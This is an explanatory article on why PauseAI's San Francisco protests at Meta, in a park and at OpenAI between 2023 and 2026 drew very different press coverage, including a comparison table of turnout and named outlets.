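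PauseAI's press page fits Elmore's account. It lists six articles about a protest at OpenAI in February 2024, and none that it identifies as about the October protest day. But the page is a poor record. Two undated headlines about PauseAI protesters who want to halt AI development could refer to almost any of the group's protests. In a copy of another version of the page, the section for American coverage is empty. Neither version includes IEEE Spectrum's article on the Meta protest, so an article about the October protest could be missing too.

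Local London papers gave events elsewhere some coverage. Westminster Extra previewed the London protest, and the Islington Tribune covered the one at Bletchley Park on 1 November. The Campaign for AI Safety, an allied group, publicised the protest day by directing its newsletter readers to highlights and speeches on LinkedIn. Elmore thought the San Francisco protest got a little more attention online than the Meta protest had. Before the San Francisco protest, a LessWrong commenter had noticed that people who thought the movement was crazy were "having fun with it on social media".

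### The protest outside Meta's office

The Meta protest began at 4pm on Friday 29 September 2023, at 250 Howard Street in San Francisco. Elmore counted 25 people. She had chosen the time so that the protesters could talk to employees leaving work.

Elmore (2023) announced the Meta protest ten days beforehand in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*. The protesters objected to Meta publishing the weights, or trained parameters, of its Llama models. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run and modify the model. OpenAI and Google kept their weights private and let people use their models only through an online service, where the company could filter inputs and outputs.

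In their press release, which insideHPC ran as *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), the organisers argued that someone with the weights can strip out a model's safety training, and that Meta had also released a version of Llama 2 that never had any. Meta could not recall a model if it later turned out to be dangerous. Elmore wanted governments to regulate AI like medicines or aircraft, so that companies had to make it safe before releasing it. The complaint against Meta was much narrower than the demand for a pause, and PauseAI lists the Meta protest as not officially its own.

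The complaint against Meta was hard to explain. The announcement called Meta's models "fundamentally unsafe", and one commenter objected that existing models were nowhere near as dangerous as the ones most AI safety people worried about. The commenter warned that such claims could make the whole field look like alarmists in five or ten years. The first version of the announcement also accused Meta of not being truly open source. That sounded like a demand for more openness when the protesters wanted less, and Elmore deleted it as too confusing.

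Another commenter, who had worked in animal advocacy, thought this kind of precision mattered little in a protest. They thought most of the public would only take in that the company's AI work was bad, and that this was enough to put pressure on the company. They also expected sympathetic reporting, because the media had "a really healthy appetite for criticizing tech companies".

At least two outlets reported on the protest within about a week. IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of an engineers' association, began with the wider dispute over open-source AI, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*. It then described the protest in one sentence before turning to people who think openness is the only way to build trust in AI. DailyAI quoted Elmore and a banner that said "Don't open source doomsday". It also discussed how Meta's strategy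 threatened its competitors, and ended by doubting that leaving AI to a few companies would be any better.

Both are specialist outlets, yet Elmore recalled that she "almost couldn't handle the level of interest". There were probably other articles, or interviews that were never turned into articles.

### Elmore's explanations

Crowd size doesn't explain the difference in press interest, since more people came in October than in September. Small crowds had not deterred reporters before, either. In a reply under the Meta announcement, a commenter who was apparently Elmore wrote that WIRED and the Guardian had covered PauseAI even though each of its protests had drawn fewer than ten people.

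Elmore suggested that the Meta protest had been a novelty because it was the first AI safety protest in the US, or at least the first at Meta. It was not the first in the US, as PauseAI lists one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May 2023 and another at the UN building in New York on 3 June. Reporters may not have heard of either, so the Meta protest may still have seemed new to them. But if novelty had been the main attraction, interest should have kept falling after October, and instead it rose again at the next protest.

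Elmore's other explanation was that the Meta protest in September had been a clearer story. Protesters outside a company's building want the company to stop what it is doing, and anyone can see who is on each side. In October, people stood in a park, in solidarity with people in other cities, to talk about a meeting in another country. She thought this might have been "just too tenuous".

A fair amount of evidence suggests that the press is more likely to cover a protest with an obvious opponent. Politico reported on five people outside a Microsoft office in Brussels, and two local papers covered PauseAI's protest at Google DeepMind in London. The Bletchley Park protest did not target a company, but it took place at the summit, so a local paper could cover it as a nearby event. Protests without an obvious opponent can still get into the press. *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development*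 (Gordon, 2024) covered PauseAI's protests before the Seoul summit for TIME, and WIRED wrote about them too. But those articles were about an international campaign, and a single crowd in a San Francisco park might not have received its own article.

PauseAI's October press release was also less useful to a local reporter than the one for the Meta protest. The Meta release gave a street address and a time, and quoted Elmore, who would be there. The October release gave the American location only as "US, California, San Francisco" and quoted only Meindertsma and Clifford, who were both in Europe. Elmore may have sent local reporters something more specific, but if they had only the October release, they would have needed to find out where to go.

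She also suspected that many journalists "already had things they wanted to say about Meta", and that the protest turned these into a story. They asked her about other ways Meta had angered people. The two articles support her suspicion, because both treat the protest as part of an existing argument about open-source AI. The summit was also in the news, but it was a long way from San Francisco.

Two protests are too few to tell these causes apart. The Meta protest came first, targeted a company and took place at that company's office on a working day. The October protest differed in all of these ways. The existing argument about Meta and the presence of a local opponent seem more plausible explanations than novelty. Elmore said she had "not cracked what makes the media interested".

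The day after the October protest, she promised to post a review of both events, including their short-term results, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. There is no sign that she published it, and the 2024 interview is the nearest thing to it. If the review had listed which reporters she contacted each time and how many replied, it could have helped show whether they turned the October story down or never heard about it.

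### Back to a company's office

In the interview, Elmore said that her next protest would be at OpenAI, partly because people find a complaint easier to understand when they can see who it is about. PauseAI and another group, No AGI, organised that protest for Monday 12 February 2024. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that surpasses human intelligence. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* reports that dozens of people came and pleaded with engineers to quit their work on advanced AI.

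This time the press covered the protest. PauseAI lists reports from Bloomberg, VentureBeat, Futurism, NHK World Japan and three other outlets, and The Decoder published an eighth, *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*. Elmore's choice of place seems to have worked, but the protest also responded to recent news. OpenAI had removed a ban on military uses from its usage policy in January, and the protesters demanded that it stop working with the Pentagon.

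Much of the coverage focused on that news. Of the six headlines on PauseAI's press page, four mention the military or the Pentagon, and none mentions a pause. The Decoder did report that the protesters' main concern was artificial general intelligence.

The military message also drew criticism among Elmore's allies. A critic in the effective altruism movement called it misleading because OpenAI's known work with the Pentagon was on open-source cybersecurity, and the two had also discussed preventing suicide among veterans. OpenAI's policy still prohibited using its services to develop weapons. The critic said three or four pro-Palestinian activists came because they thought OpenAI was helping the military. Elmore replied that she had not expected people to assume the work involved weapons, and that she regretted the miscommunication.

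In a later funding request on Manifund, PauseAI US still described some protests as against companies and others as in support of international cooperation. It valued media attention for both.

### The marches of 2026

The larger San Francisco marches of 2026, organised by another group, Stop the AI Race, also went to company offices. On Saturday 21 March, protesters walked from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Tech Newsday put the number at nearly 200, while one speaker described a crowd of about 150. Members of PauseAI took part, and Elmore gave a speech, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

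On Saturday 11 July, the group marched from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. Sloan estimated a crowd in the low hundreds in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). Sloan, a novelist, would not have joined a march against AI in general, but went because of the "elegance" of the demand that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing if all the others credibly did the same.

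In October 2023, PauseAI asked companies to support a pause in principle. This was one of three requests, and the protesters made it in a park. In 2026, marchers made a very similar demand outside the companies' offices, and it was their only one.

| San Francisco protest | Place | Turnout | Coverage that can be named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2023 | Meta's office | 25 | IEEE Spectrum, DailyAI |
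| 21 October 2023 | A park | 30 to 40 | None |
| 12 February 2024 | OpenAI's office | Dozens | Bloomberg, VentureBeat, The Decoder and five others |
| 21 March 2026 | Offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | About 150 to nearly 200 | ABC7 San Francisco, Tech Newsday |
| 11 July 2026 | Offices of OpenAI and Anthropic | Low hundreds | A participant's blog |

The March protest suggests that quiet weekend newsrooms don't fully explain the lower press interest in October 2023. It was also on a Saturday, and the local television station ABC7 covered it, as the summary in Briefly's *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI as White House pushes national framework* shows. It is weaker evidence on whether company offices attract reporters, because the crowd was around four to six times as large as in October 2023 and the public had become much more worried about AI. ABC7 could also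 connect the protest to a national story, the White House's newly released plan for AI legislation.
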